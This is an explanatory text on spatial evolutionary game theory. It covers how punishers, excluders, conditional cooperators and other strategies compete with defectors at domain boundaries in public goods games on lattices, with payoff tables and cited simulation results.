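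In simulations with γ = 0.01, plain cooperators survived once the reward β exceeded 0.775, but only near rewarding cooperators. Their survival also let defectors return, even though rewarding cooperators had eliminated defectors at slightly smaller rewards. Plain cooperators spread among the rewarding ones, defectors invaded plain cooperators who no longer had rewarding cooperators nearby, and rewarding cooperators then displaced the defectors. All three strategies survived until β reached about 0.873, when defectors died out again.

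Players can also protect a domain by behaving differently at its edge. The conditional cooperators in the 2012 model contribute to a group only if enough of its other members are cooperators of any type. A type-0 player always contributes, a type-3 player needs at least three other cooperators, and a type-4 player contributes only if the group has no defectors.

These conditions help cooperators at a step in the boundary. There, the cooperator's five groups contain one, two, three, four and five cooperators, while the defector's contain none, one, two, three and four. Type-4 players contribute only to the group with five, so the cooperator earns r − 1 and the defector earns nothing. Type-j cooperators earn more than defectors at a step when r exceeds 5 − j. The estimated threshold for r falls from 5 for plain cooperators to 1 for type 4.

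Szolnoki and Perc's simulations followed the same order. Each started with equal numbers of plain cooperators, defectors and one conditional type. The stricter the conditional type, the lower the r at which cooperation could survive. With type 4 present, defectors died out even when r was barely above 1.

At r = 1.05, with only type-4 players and defectors on the lattice, hardly anyone contributed at the start because almost every group contained a defector. Within ten Monte Carlo steps, type-4 players had formed clusters, contributing in the interior but mostly not at the edge. Those at the edge gave defectors nothing to exploit but still earned from the fully cooperative groups further inside. By 100 steps, this thin layer had confined the defectors to rounded patches, which then shrank and disappeared. This cannot happen in a well-mixed population, where type-4 players meet defectors in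 almost every group and so almost never contribute.

Less cautious cooperators can delay this process. When all five types of cooperator competed with defectors at very low r, types 0 to 3 took sites from type 4 and slowed its advance. Defectors soon eliminated those four types, and type 4 then eliminated the defectors.

### When a mixed boundary has no effect, and when it causes an extinction

Extra strategies at a boundary may not affect how domains grow. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, describe a game with five strategies in which players of strategies 1 and 2 benefit when their neighbours use the same strategy as they do. The other three strategies are neutral. Under the logit rule, players can switch to any strategy, including one that no neighbour uses, but are more likely to choose those that would earn more against their current neighbours.

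At a step in the boundary between domains of strategies 1 and 2, a player has two neighbours of each kind. Their effects cancel, so all five strategies would earn the same payoff, and the neutral strategies gather there. They give neither side an advantage, and the average width of the domains still grows with the square root of time, as it does without them.

This result depends on the number of extra strategies and how noisy the choices are. With 50 strategies and noise K = 0.52, a disordered mixture of all of them invaded a domain of strategy 1. At a step in the boundary between the two, strategy 1 has a relative weight of exp(2/K), or about 47, because two neighbours support it. The 48 neutral strategies have a weight of 1 each, so together they slightly outweigh strategy 1, although none of them earns more.

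Boundary structure similarly has no apparent effect on how domains grow over time in games where each species preys on one other in a closed loop. With an even number of species, the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones separate into two opposing kinds of domain. Avelino, Bazeia and colleagues (2013), in *Interfaces with internal structures in generalized rock-paper-scissors models*, found that with eight or ten species, members of opposing domains that do not prey on each other keep forming small mixed patches along the boundary. With four or six species, no such patches last. In all four cases, the typical domain width grew as time to a power between 0.46 and 0.51, close to the expected 0.5.

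In both examples, the opposing domains are evenly matched because the rules treat them alike. A third strategy between cooperators and defectors usually affects the two sides differently, as punishers do when they fine only defectors. So the lack of effect in symmetrical games is weak evidence that a third strategy would have no effect in a public goods game.

A mixed boundary can also lead to the loss of a whole domain. Labavić and Meyer-Ortmanns (2016), in *Rock-paper-scissors played within competing domains in predator-prey games*, simulated six species that each prey on three others. The species separate into two domains of three, whose members mix at the boundary. These mixtures are unstable, and one domain eventually disappears along with all three of its species. Which domain survives depends on the starting conditions.

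The extinction can take a very long time. When the predation rate was one to two times the death rate from crowding, all six species oscillated at the boundary. In numerical solutions on a larger lattice, both domains still existed after a million time units, whereas one died out on smaller lattices or when individuals moved faster. At higher predation rates, one domain took over and then lost two of its three species.

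In other cases, neither domain survives. *Competition of alliances in a cyclically dominant eight-species population* (2023) describes two domains of four species each. A mixture of all eight species forms at their boundary and then replaces both domains.

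## Cooperative strategies that beat defectors only together

A mixed boundary can also help contributors. In Szolnoki and Chen's exclusion game, two kinds of contributor can gain ground against defectors together, even though each kind would lose ground to them on its own.

Without an excluder, a group shares its pool as in the basic game. A single excluder shuts out all the defectors in its group, and the contributors then divide the whole pool, which comes to r each. If the group has N contributors, d defectors and p punishers, and β is the fine, γ the cost of punishment and c the cost of exclusion, the payoffs from one group are:

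| Strategy | No excluder in the group | At least one excluder |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | rN/5 − 1 | r − 1 |
| Punisher | rN/5 − 1 − γd/4 | r − 1 − γd/4 |
| Excluder | (does not arise) | r − 1 − cd/4 |
| Defector | rN/5 − βp/4 | −βp/4 |

Suppose r = 3.8 and c = 8, so an excluder loses 2 for each defector in the group. It earns 0.8 with one defector and −1.2 with two. In both cases, a cooperator in the same group earns 2.8 and a defector earns 0. So within any such group, the cooperator earns more than the excluder that protects it.

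One excluder is enough to shut out every defector in a group, but each additional excluder gives up just as much payoff as the first. Having cooperators in place of the additional excluders can therefore raise the group's total payoff. For example, in a group of four contributors and one defector, four excluders earn a total of 3.2. Four cooperators earn a total of 8.16, and the defector earns 3.04. One excluder and three cooperators earn a total of 9.2, and the defector earns nothing.

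### How much exclusion can cost

Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, calculated when excluders can beat defectors in a well-mixed population. A rare excluder usually lands in a group with four defectors, where it earns r − 1 and bears the whole of c. Excluders can therefore spread from small numbers only if c is below r − 1, which is 2.8 at r = 3.8. Above that limit, the outcome depends on the starting mix. At c = 8, excluders must start as more than 65 per cent of the population to beat defectors.

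Szolnoki and Chen found much higher cost limits on the lattice, with no head start needed. At r = 3.8, excluders alone beat defectors as long as exclusion cost less than 6.749, the value approached in the round-island experiment as the islands grew. With cooperators also present, the limit rose to 9.442.

When the cost is below 6.749, excluders beat defectors on their own. Between 6.749 and 9.442, they lose to defectors on their own but win when cooperators are also present. Above 9.442, excluders die out even with cooperators present, leaving the basic game, in which cooperators and defectors coexist at this value of r.

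The middle range is odd because cooperators help excluders there without doing any of the excluding. They benefit from exclusion for free, yet their presence raises the maximum cost that excluders can bear by 40 per cent.

### How a free rider shelters an excluder

Players compare their total payoffs over five groups, and an excluder's total depends on how many defectors it meets in those groups. At r = 3.8, an excluder earns 14 before it pays for exclusion. At c = 8, each payment is 2, so after all its payments the excluder has 0 on a straight boundary, the same as the defector opposite, and −6 at a step.

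When a single row of cooperators separates the excluders from the defectors, an excluder in the row behind them shares just one group with a defector, so it makes one payment and earns 12. The cooperator in front of it earns 10.96 in total, because four of its five groups contain an excluder or have no defectors. It loses 0.24 in the fifth, where it is the only contributor.

The following table gives the lead of the contributor at the boundary over the defector it faces, for r = 3.8 and c = 8:

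| Contributors at the boundary | Straight boundary | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Excluders only | 0 | −6.0 |
| Cooperators only | 3.4 | −1.2 |
| One row of cooperators, excluders behind | 8.7 | 6.4 |

Each strategy alone earns less than defectors at a step, but the two arranged in layers earn more than defectors in every case in the table. The cooperators spare the excluders most of their payments, and the excluders prevent defectors from earning most of what they could from the cooperators.

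The arrangement partly renews itself. An excluder in the second row earns slightly more than the cooperator in front of it, so the cooperator will often copy it. The new excluder then faces the defectors, its earnings drop to 0, and it will probably copy a cooperator beside it. But if the cooperators become two rows thick, those at the front no longer share any group with both defectors and excluders. Their lead then falls to what it would be with cooperators alone, and defectors can advance at the steps until they reach excluders again.

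This calculation assumes tidy boundaries, so it cannot reproduce the figure of 9.442. But it does show that an excluder facing defectors on a straight boundary loses whenever c exceeds 8. At costs between 8 and 9.442, excluders can therefore prevail only if another strategy shields them from defectors much of the time.

Sasaki and Uchida describe a related effect in well-mixed populations, an instance of Simpson's paradox. In every group that contains cooperators, excluders and defectors, cooperators earn more than excluders, yet excluders can earn more on average across the population. This is because an excluder can always keep defectors out of its own group, while many cooperators end up in groups with no excluder. On a lattice, players' positions create the same kind of difference.

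### Punishers and excluders at r = 2

At r = 2, cooperators offer little protection against defectors. In the opening example, which uses this value of r with a fine of 0.6, a punishment cost of 0.01 and an exclusion cost of 2.4, punishers and excluders each failed when combined only with cooperators but succeeded together.

The same calculation as before shows what punishers may contribute. Here are the leads over a neighbouring defector at these settings:

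| Contributors at the boundary | Straight boundary | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Punishers only | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Excluders only | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| One row of cooperators, excluders behind | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| One row of punishers, excluders behind | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Cooperators and punishers both hold their boundary against defectors when excluders are immediately behind them. Once they have spread further and the excluders are out of range, cooperators earn less than defectors even on a straight boundary, so defectors quickly replace them and reach the excluders. Punishers still earn more than defectors along straight stretches, and at steps in the boundary they fall behind by less than cooperators do. Punishing reduces the payoff of a punisher on a straight boundary by only 0.0175 in total.

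Punishers and excluders needed about 4,000 steps to win, whereas defectors won the other two contests in about 100, which suggests that the punishers and excluders won narrowly. Both losing combinations included cooperators, who take ground from punishers and excluders alike, so those defeats don't establish that excluders, for example, would lose if they faced only defectors.

Punishers and excluders are not natural partners. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki found in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* that exclusion always outperforms the corresponding type of punishment, whether individuals act on their own or through a common fund. On the lattice at r = 2, however, whether either strategy outlasts the defectors matters more than which of the two does better.

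### Which partner needs the other

The term "alliance" covers different relationships between cooperative strategies. Two strategies may depend on each other, so that each would lose to defectors alone, or one may be able to beat defectors by itself and shelter the other, which would not survive without it. Even after defectors die out, neutral drift may eliminate one of the surviving strategies.

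Punishers and excluders at r = 2 look mutually dependent, subject to the gap just mentioned. Cooperators and excluders at r = 3.8 are harder to classify. In the middle range of costs, each needs the other to eliminate defectors, but only excluders need the other to survive. Without excluders, cooperators still survive because 3.8 is just above their survival threshold of 3.74, but they share the lattice with defectors.

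*Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2015) gives a clear case of one-sided shelter. Its contributors fall into six classes, C0 to C5, which differ in how often they punish. C0 never punishes, C3 punishes with probability 0.6, and C5 punishes whenever its group contains a defector. If anyone in a group punishes, every defector there pays a fine, and those who punished split a cost equal to the total of the fines. A lone punisher facing four defectors therefore pays four times as much as each defector.

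At r = 3.5 and a fine of 0.42, Chen and colleagues let these classes face defectors on a lattice of 100 by 100 players:

- C5 alone spread from 8 per cent of the sites to the whole lattice.
- C3 alone lost everything, although it started with a majority.
- C3 and C5 together, starting with half the sites between them, eliminated the defectors, and C3 ended with almost half the lattice.
- C2 in place of C3 died out, after which C5 eliminated the defectors as it had done alone.

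C5 needed nobody. Chen and colleagues call the result for C3 and C5 cooperation between punishing strategies, but the help went in one direction.

C2 and C3 both lose to defectors when alone, but C5 saved only C3. Chen and colleagues attributed this to how quickly each class loses. They ran each class separately against defectors, starting from compact domains, and recorded its share over time. All three classes gained a little ground at first, while the boundaries were still straight. Once the boundaries became irregular, C2 collapsed quickly and C3 declined slowly. With C5 present, C3 therefore survived until C5 had eliminated the defectors, while C2 died out before then.

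So C3 survives mainly because a competitor disappears in time. The excluder's payoff, by contrast, rises by 12 when a row of cooperators stands in front of it. In the simulations with C3 and C5, C3 does not need to match defectors, as long as it loses to them slowly enough to outlast that competitor.

The same thing happened when all six classes started in random positions, even for C0, the cooperators who never punish. At r = 3.5 they would die out almost at once if they faced defectors alone. At high fines, they held a considerable share of the lattice at the end because stricter classes had removed the defectors.

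Protecting other cooperative strategies can also slow a strategy down. In Szolnoki and Perc's game with conditional cooperators, this happens to the most cautious type when r is high enough for the less cautious types to survive. The protection is again one-sided, since the most cautious type shields the others from defectors and gets no protection in return.

### Partners that have to stay mixed

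If two strategies protect each other only at close range, separating them puts both at risk. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, showed this with an earlier version of the punishment game, in which defectors beat both cooperators and punishers one against one. They placed a stripe of contributors beside defectors and tried three ways of dividing up the punishing, with r = 3.6 and a fine of 1.

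In one run, cooperators and punishers changed roles only by copying a neighbour. Cooperators next to punishers invaded the defectors, but as they advanced they moved away from the punishers they depended on, and defectors retook the ground. Inside the stripe, where there were no defectors, cooperators and punishers earned the same and drifted into separate patches. Defectors beat each kind of patch in turn and took over the lattice.

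In the other two runs, contributors switched between punishing and not punishing, either at random with a probability of one half or by alternating every round. Contributors now took over the whole lattice, even though the fine and r were unchanged. About half of them were punishing at any time, but they could no longer separate into punishers and non-punishers. Chen and colleagues compare this with Parrondo's paradox, in which a player who alternates between two losing games can come out ahead.

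This sorting can help punishers. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) studied cooperators, defectors and punishers at r = 3.8, with a fine of 0.3 and a punishment cost of 0.2. Soon only small islands of contributors remained, and drift quickly sorted them into islands of cooperators and islands of punishers. The punishers could beat defectors without help, so they benefited from being separated from the cooperators, who had been free-riding on their punishment. The punishers spread, and the cooperators died out.

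Drift separated the two kinds of contributors in both models. Where neither kind could beat defectors alone, both lost to them once separated, but separation helped punishers where they could beat defectors on their own. A practical test of whether two cooperative strategies depend on each other is to separate them and check whether either still advances against defectors.

Helbing and colleagues also describe a pair of strategies that stay mixed: cooperators and punishing defectors. Punishing defectors pay nothing into the pool but bear a cost to fine other defectors. (Some models call them immoralists, and call punishing cooperators moralists.) Punishing defectors can't survive without cooperators to exploit, because plain defectors have the same income and no punishment costs. Cooperators benefit because punishing defectors keep plain defectors scarce nearby.

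At r = 3.8, with a fine of 0.6 and a punishment cost of 0.05, cooperators and punishing defectors together drove out plain defectors. The ratio of cooperators to punishing defectors stayed almost constant as they spread. Cooperators who moved into new territory alone would have too few punishers among them, and plain defectors would return, while punishing defectors who moved in alone would have too few contributors to exploit. Either imbalance corrects itself, which does not happen between partners who earn the same.

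The balance depends on the fine, because punishing defectors also fine one another. With a punishment cost of 0.01, plain defectors reappeared when the fine exceeded about 2.17, and the punishing defectors vanished at about 3.88. Above that, the outcome was the same as without punishment. Here too, the cooperators' dependence is partial, because at r = 3.8 they could have survived alongside plain defectors anyway. But Helbing and colleagues report similar results at lower values of r, where cooperators would die out without punishing defectors, so the two strategies fully depend on each other.

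### After the last defector

Once C3 and C5 had eliminated the defectors, each held about half the lattice and neutral drift began. Under the voter-model rule, which Chen and colleagues also apply, C3 then had a nearly even chance of taking over the whole lattice, although it would have lost to defectors alone.

*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) derives that rule for populations in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. On other networks, players with more neighbours have more influence on the outcome, so the shares alone would mislead. On a star network, for example, a single dissenter in the centre has a 50 per cent chance of converting everybody.

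Scaled down to a square lattice of 100 by 100 players, the voter-model simulations described earlier would take roughly 40,000 Monte Carlo steps before one strategy occupies every site. Punishers and excluders removed the defectors at r = 2 in about a tenth of that time.

Some pairs of strategies do not become neutral once defectors are gone. In *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2021), the punishers are mercenaries who contribute nothing to the pool, share in its proceeds, and pay a fixed cost in every group, whether or not it contains a defector. At r = 3, with no tax to support them, mercenaries eliminated defectors over a range of costs and then coexisted permanently with cooperators.

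The payoffs show why. With the defectors gone, a mercenary is simply a free rider who pays a fixed cost G in each group. Adding G to everyone's payoff changes no comparison, and it leaves a public goods game in which contributing costs 1 − G instead of 1. That is the basic game again with an effective synergy factor of 3/(1 − G). Using the basic game's thresholds of 3.74 and 5.49, the two should coexist when G is between about 0.20 and 0.45. (The effective noise rises as well, which shifts these limits slightly.)

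Below that range, mercenaries should crowd out the cooperators, and they did when the cost of punishment was low and fines were high. This leaves nobody to contribute. Above the range, cooperators beat mercenaries, which exposes the cooperators to defectors again. At a cost of 0.5 and a fine of 0.4, all three strategies persisted, each beating one of the others.

Cooperators need the mercenaries here because they can't survive among defectors at r = 3. Mercenaries can beat defectors without cooperators, although they then have no common pool to draw on. The partnership lasts even though only the cooperators need it to survive defectors, whereas C3 and C5 outlive the defectors but then one eliminates the other by chance. A tax of 0.2 per player in each group, paid to the mercenaries, can end the partnership. When fines were low, this tax led to defectors and mercenaries coexisting without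 any cooperators.

Neutral partners can also lose their protection if defectors keep returning, for example through mutation. Sasaki and Uchida's formulas imply that, in a well-mixed population at r = 3.8, excluders need to make up only about 2 per cent of contributors to stop a few defectors from spreading. But at an exclusion cost of 8, cooperators earn more than excluders on average whenever defectors are present. Each failed invasion would therefore slightly reduce the excluders' share, until too few remained to stop the next one. When the exclusion cost is low, excluders gain on cooperators if they become rare, so enough of them can remain to keep defectors out.

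A few defectors that never die out can also upset a mixture, just as returning defectors can. At r = 4, where even C0 can coexist with defectors, Chen and colleagues found that a fine of about 0.2 left only C3 and defectors on the lattice. Several of the classes that disappeared could each have survived alone against defectors. C3 was the most effective class at this fine but could not eliminate the defectors, so it kept its advantage over the other classes until they died out. At higher fines, C3 eliminated the defectors quickly, and other classes survived alongside it.

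## How defectors decide which cooperators survive

In simulations by Chen and colleagues at r = 4, the punishing class C3 displaced other classes that could each have survived alone among defectors. This is an example of indirect territorial competition, in which two cooperative strategies form separate clusters with defectors in between. The two strategies seldom meet, so each gains or loses ground mainly against defectors. The one that does better against defectors spreads into areas they have taken from the other, so the other can die out without losing a direct contest.

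Cooperators and punishers depend on the same territory, so a slight advantage against defectors can decide which of them survives. Perc and colleagues note that this often makes the long-run outcome change abruptly. At r = 3.8, a small rise in the fine can cause punishers to replace all the cooperators. If punishing costs too much relative to the fine, cooperators do better against defectors, and the punishers die out instead. By contrast, Helbing and colleagues found in *Punish, but not too hard* that once punishers had replaced cooperators, the defectors' share fell smoothly as the fine rose. With a punishment cost of 0.1, it reached zero at a fine of 0.326.

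### Cooperators, defectors, moralists and immoralists

In their paper on moral standards, Helbing and colleagues simulated four strategies. They were cooperators, defectors, punishers (here called moralists) and punishing defectors (immoralists).

In the payoffs below, β is the fine, γ is the cost of punishment, and each N counts the players of one strategy among the other four members of a group (M for moralists, I for immoralists):

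| Strategy | Payoff from one group |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | r(N_C + N_M + 1)/5 − 1 |
| Defector | r(N_C + N_M)/5 − β(N_M + N_I)/4 |
| Moralist | Cooperator's payoff − γ(N_D + N_I)/4 |
| Immoralist | Defector's payoff − γ(N_D + N_I)/4 |

In a well-mixed population, a cooperator earns more than a defector only if β times the share of punishing players exceeds 1 − r/5. At r = 3.5 and a fine of β = 0.6, moralists and immoralists must together make up more than half the population. That share is hard to sustain while cooperators keep increasing relative to moralists, so defectors usually take over.

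On a lattice, the result can be the opposite. Helbing and colleagues started one run with equal numbers of all four strategies on a 100 by 100 lattice, with r = 4.4 and the fine and cost both set to 0.1. After 10 Monte Carlo steps, defectors were the most common. By 100 steps, cooperators had overtaken them by forming clusters, and the immoralists had almost disappeared. By 500 steps, cooperators and moralists held separate clusters with defectors between them. By 2,000 steps, defectors had eliminated the cooperators, and moralists held most of the lattice alongside a few remaining defectors.

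Cooperators would have survived here against defectors alone, since 4.4 is well above their survival threshold of 3.74. They died out because moralists did better against the same defectors. This is surprising at first, because a moralist loses as much by punishing a defector as the defector loses by being punished. Where the two meet along a straight boundary or at a step, the fines and costs cancel, so a moralist's lead over a defector is the same as a cooperator's.

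The balance changes where defectors are scarce. A lone defector surrounded by moralists pays 0.5 in fines over its five groups, while each moralist next to it pays only 0.05. The defector still earns 1.91 more than its neighbours, but among cooperators it would earn 2.36 more. When it compares payoffs with a neighbour, it has a 2.1 per cent chance of copying a moralist, compared with 0.9 per cent for a cooperator. This small difference recurs wherever a defector gets into a cluster of contributors, and it may explain much of the moralists' success at this high value of r.

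Moralists and defectors can coexist over a range of fines, although one might expect a slightly higher fine to let moralists take over completely. Helbing and colleagues explain this by the shape of the clusters. Changing the fine changes how curved the cluster boundaries are, and therefore how many neighbours of their own kind the players at the boundaries have. This partly offsets the change in payoffs.

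Moralists also displaced cooperators when groups had 9, 13, 21 or 25 members instead of five, and results were similar on random networks in which everyone had four neighbours.

### Why a few defectors speed up the last stage

If fines are high relative to costs, moralists eliminate defectors before defectors can eliminate cooperators. Moralists and cooperators then earn the same, and only neutral drift can remove either. Because of this drift, Helbing and colleagues ran some simulations for up to 10 million steps on lattices of 400 by 400 players.

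They describe moralists as the eventual winners because moralists are in the majority when the last defector disappears, but under neutral drift a majority only improves their chance of winning. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, give a better reason for treating such outcomes as victories for punishers. If defectors reappear, even rarely, the two cooperative strategies no longer earn the same, and punishers gain the advantage.

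In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues tested this on a lattice of 1,600 by 1,600 players. They began with 60 per cent moralists, 40 per cent cooperators and no defectors. Without mutation, the two shares hardly changed. In other runs, each player had a one in a million chance per update of switching to a random strategy, or about 2.6 mutations per Monte Carlo step across the lattice. This was enough for moralists to win quickly.

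A new defector among moralists soon disappears because the fines are too high, but one among cooperators spreads because r is too low for them to resist. Moralists next to the growing patch of defectors then invade it, taking over ground that cooperators held before. The number of defectors rises during this process and falls again once moralists hold most of the lattice.

On a finite lattice, these mutations can change the outcome, so Helbing and colleagues understate their effect by comparing them to a catalyst, which only speeds up a process. With a 60–40 start and no mutation, cooperators would have a 40 per cent chance of eventually taking over by drift, but with mutation they lose ground each time a defector establishes itself among them.

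More frequent mutations remove the benefit. With a fine and cost of 0.6 each at r = 3.5, moralists stayed dominant up to a mutation probability of about one in 1,000. At about one in 100, defectors took over almost the whole lattice, because new strategies appeared everywhere and broke up the clusters. Moralists can withstand more mutation when fines are higher. Cooperation collapsed at much lower mutation rates in Takesue's game, but cooperators there could not punish the defectors that appeared among them.

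### When moralists and immoralists need each other

Immoralists usually die out early and make no difference to the result, because plain defectors have the same income without the cost of punishing.

Helbing and colleagues found an exception at r = 3.5 when the punishment cost was very low. With a fine of 0.12 and a cost of 0.005, defectors eliminated the cooperators within 250 steps and held most of the lattice. Moralists and immoralists then spread while staying close to each other. By 12,000 steps the plain defectors were gone, and the two punishing strategies shared the lattice.

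Immoralists depend on moralists because nobody else is left to contribute. They help moralists in turn by lowering the payoffs of nearby defectors, which at these settings reduces their own payoffs only slightly. An immoralist surrounded by plain defectors loses 0.025 over its five groups, while each defector next to it loses 0.06. In the earlier pairing of cooperators with punishing defectors at r = 3.8, ordinary cooperators made the contributions, but at r = 3.5 they disappear too quickly to do this.

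The partnership breaks down if the cost of punishment rises too high (above about 0.013 at r = 3.5), because immoralists then fall too far behind plain defectors. Raising the fine also ends it, as in the earlier pairing, because immoralists are fined too. Since the partnership survives only within these narrow limits, it is weak evidence that hypocritical punishment generally supports cooperation.

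### Defectors who punish cooperators

Some defectors in experiments punish contributors instead of other defectors, a behavior called antisocial punishment. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) adds this strategy to a game with cooperators, defectors and punishers. Punishers fine both kinds of defector, and antisocial punishers fine both kinds of contributor. The fine and the cost of punishing are the same for both types of punisher, and they scale with the number of targets as before.

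At r = 3.8, antisocial punishment had little effect. With a punishment cost of 0.4, cooperators and defectors coexisted until the fine reached 0.229, when punishers abruptly replaced the cooperators. Defectors disappeared at fines above 0.361. With a punishment cost of 0.02, antisocial punishers replaced plain defectors at a fine of 0.284 and coexisted with punishers over a narrow range. The two kinds of defector competed indirectly through their success against punishers, just as two kinds of contributor can compete through their success against defectors.

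At r = 3, contributors cannot survive through clustering alone. When Szolnoki and Perc simulated only punishers and antisocial punishers, the punishers died out whatever the fine and cost. But when plain defectors and cooperators were also present, punishers could take over the whole lattice.

The payoffs at the boundary help to explain both results. With a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.36, a punisher leads the player it faces by these amounts:

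| Punisher faces | Straight boundary | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain defectors | 2.37 | −0.90 |
| Antisocial punishers | 1.60 | −2.00 |

Against antisocial punishers, the fines and costs on the two sides cancel in both positions, so the leads are the same as in the basic game at r = 3, where defectors win. Plain defectors are easier to beat because they pay fines without imposing any.

In a run with these settings on a lattice of 800 by 800 players, both kinds of contributor nearly vanished at first, leaving almost every site to plain defectors and antisocial punishers. These two earned the same wherever there were no contributors nearby, because antisocial punishers then had nobody to punish. One small cluster of punishers survived inside an area of plain defectors and began to grow. A thin layer of plain defectors remained around the cluster, moving outwards as it grew, and kept the antisocial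 punishers away. After 6,000 steps only punishers were left.

The layer moves because each strategy displaces the one ahead of it. Plain defectors on a straight boundary with punishers earn 2.8. An antisocial punisher in the same position would earn 2.17, because it would pay 0.63 to fine the contributors nearby. An antisocial punisher directly behind the row of plain defectors earns 0.31, because it is further from the punishers' contributions. It will therefore probably copy the defector in front of it. Punishers advance into the layer from the other side. Once the antisocial punishers have gone, punishers eliminate the plain defectors too.

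Plain defectors are therefore second-order free riders on antisocial punishment, just as cooperators are on ordinary punishment.

Szolnoki and Perc tested the layer's effect by placing two clusters of punishers among antisocial punishers, with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3. The larger cluster, which had no layer of plain defectors around it, shrank. The smaller one had a layer and grew until punishers filled the whole lattice after 2,000 steps. This is stronger evidence than the result from a random start, because the protected cluster succeeded despite being smaller.

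The cost of punishment has to fall within a certain range. If it is too high relative to the fine, all contributors die out, and the two kinds of defector are left to drift. If it is low, plain defectors gain little by not punishing, so they displace antisocial punishers more slowly. For example, at a fine of 0.52 and a cost of 0.065, punishers who support cooperation coexisted with both kinds of defector. At still lower costs, antisocial punishers can take over, so reducing the cost can harm the punishers who support cooperation.

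The random start also shows how much the result depends on population size. Among 640,000 players, the punishers only just survived the first stage. In a much smaller population they would probably have died out by chance, leaving only defectors. Szolnoki and Perc call this a finite-size effect, because in a large enough population a suitable cluster will form somewhere and spread. Using a large population is a sound way to identify the model's stable outcome, but it gives little reason to expect the same outcome in a group of a few hundred people.

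Salahshour and Han (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, found a similar advantage for punishers on a lattice under different rules. Their players pay into separate funds for punishing defectors and for punishing contributors, and each fund also fines those who do not pay into it. In a well-mixed population, antisocial punishers, who punish contributors, took over when the public good gave a low return and the punishment funds gave a high one. On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, punishers who contributed could win at much lower returns from the public good. But the funds also needed a higher return on the lattice before either kind of punishment could spread, except near the point where cooperators could survive without punishment.

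### What it means for a competitor to help

Defectors take ground from both cooperators and moralists, so they help moralists only by harming cooperators more. The timing of their disappearance therefore matters. In the run at r = 4.4, cooperators were the most common strategy after 100 steps. If every defector had vanished then, drift would have favoured cooperators over moralists. If the defectors had vanished later, when moralists were in the majority, the contest would have stalled with moralists ahead.

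In the game with antisocial punishment, plain defectors also help punishers, but only for a time. At r = 3, antisocial punishers would win if there were no plain defectors at the start. Once the antisocial punishers have died out, plain defectors are just the last free riders for punishers to remove.

A third strategy can also turn a winning punisher into a losing one. In their 2011 paper, Szolnoki and colleagues studied a harsher form of punishment, in which a punisher imposes the full fine on every defector in a group and pays the full cost each time. With r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, the outcome depended on the fine:

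| Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.997 | Defectors beat punishers directly |
| 0.997 to 1.48 | Punishers beat defectors directly, but lose in most runs on small lattices when cooperators are present |
| 1.48 to 2.10 | Cooperators, defectors and punishers coexist |
| Above 2.10 | Punishers take over |

(The model also had punishers who paid a fixed amount into a common punishment fund, but they died out at all these settings.)

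Cooperators cause the reversal by spreading along the boundary between punishers and defectors. At a fine of 1.3, a punisher on a straight boundary earns −3.4 and the defector opposite earns −6.3, so punishers should advance. But a cooperator in the punisher's place would earn 2.2, because it would spend nothing on punishment. Once cooperators fill the front row, the defector pays 1.3 in fines instead of 9.1 and earns 1.5. If the cooperators become two rows deep, the defector pays no fines and earns 2.8, more than the cooperator it faces.

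In the exclusion game, a row of cooperators could shelter excluders because a single excluder behind the row could shut a defector out of a whole group. With punishment, fines from different punishers add up, so defection becomes more profitable each time a cooperator replaces a punisher. Defectors can then advance until no punishers are left, after which they eliminate the cooperators too.

Punishers win some of these runs, more often on larger lattices. They win when a large enough cluster of them outlives the last cooperator and can spread through the defectors undisturbed. Even then, replacing one player on the cluster's edge with a cooperator can reverse the advance and let defectors take over the whole lattice.

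## Cyclic dominance among three strategies

In that game, cooperators, defectors and punishers all survived at fines between 1.48 and 2.10. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* describes the kind of loop that makes this possible on a lattice. Punishers beat defectors, defectors beat cooperators, and cooperators spread among punishers because they don't pay for punishment. The loop is the same as in rock-paper-scissors, except that it results from the payoffs instead of the rules. Similar loops arise with mercenary punishers and with pool punishment, in which players pay into a common fund for fining defectors.

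Cyclic dominance can keep cooperators alive where defectors would otherwise eliminate them. It also makes the effect of changing payoffs hard to predict, because strengthening one strategy also affects the other two.

### Shares in a well-mixed population

Suppose strategies A, B and C have shares a, b and c of a large well-mixed population. (C is just the third strategy here, not necessarily cooperators.) A replaces B at rate k_A, B replaces C at rate k_B, and C replaces A at rate k_C. Each strategy gains from meeting the one it beats and loses from meeting the one that beats it, so the shares change at these rates:

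da/dt = a(k_A b − k_C c)

db/dt = b(k_B c − k_A a)

dc/dt = c(k_C a − k_B b)

If all three strategies are present and their shares are steady, every bracket must be zero. Then k_A b = k_C c, k_B c = k_A a and k_C a = k_B b. Together with a + b + c = 1, this gives:

a = k_B/(k_A + k_B + k_C)

b = k_C/(k_A + k_B + k_C)

c = k_A/(k_A + k_B + k_C)

Each strategy's share is therefore proportional to the invasion rate between the other two. For example, if k_A = 2, k_B = 1 and k_C = 1.5, the rates add up to 4.5, and the shares are 2/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 4/9 for C. A invades fastest but is the rarest. C is the most common because A limits B, the strategy that beats C.

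### Why weakening a strategy can help it

If all three rates are 1, each strategy has a third of the population. Halving k_A to 0.5 raises the shares of A and B to 40 per cent each and cuts C's share to 20 per cent. A now replaces B more slowly, so B becomes more common and replaces more of C. With less of C to replace it, A gains a larger share despite being weaker against B.

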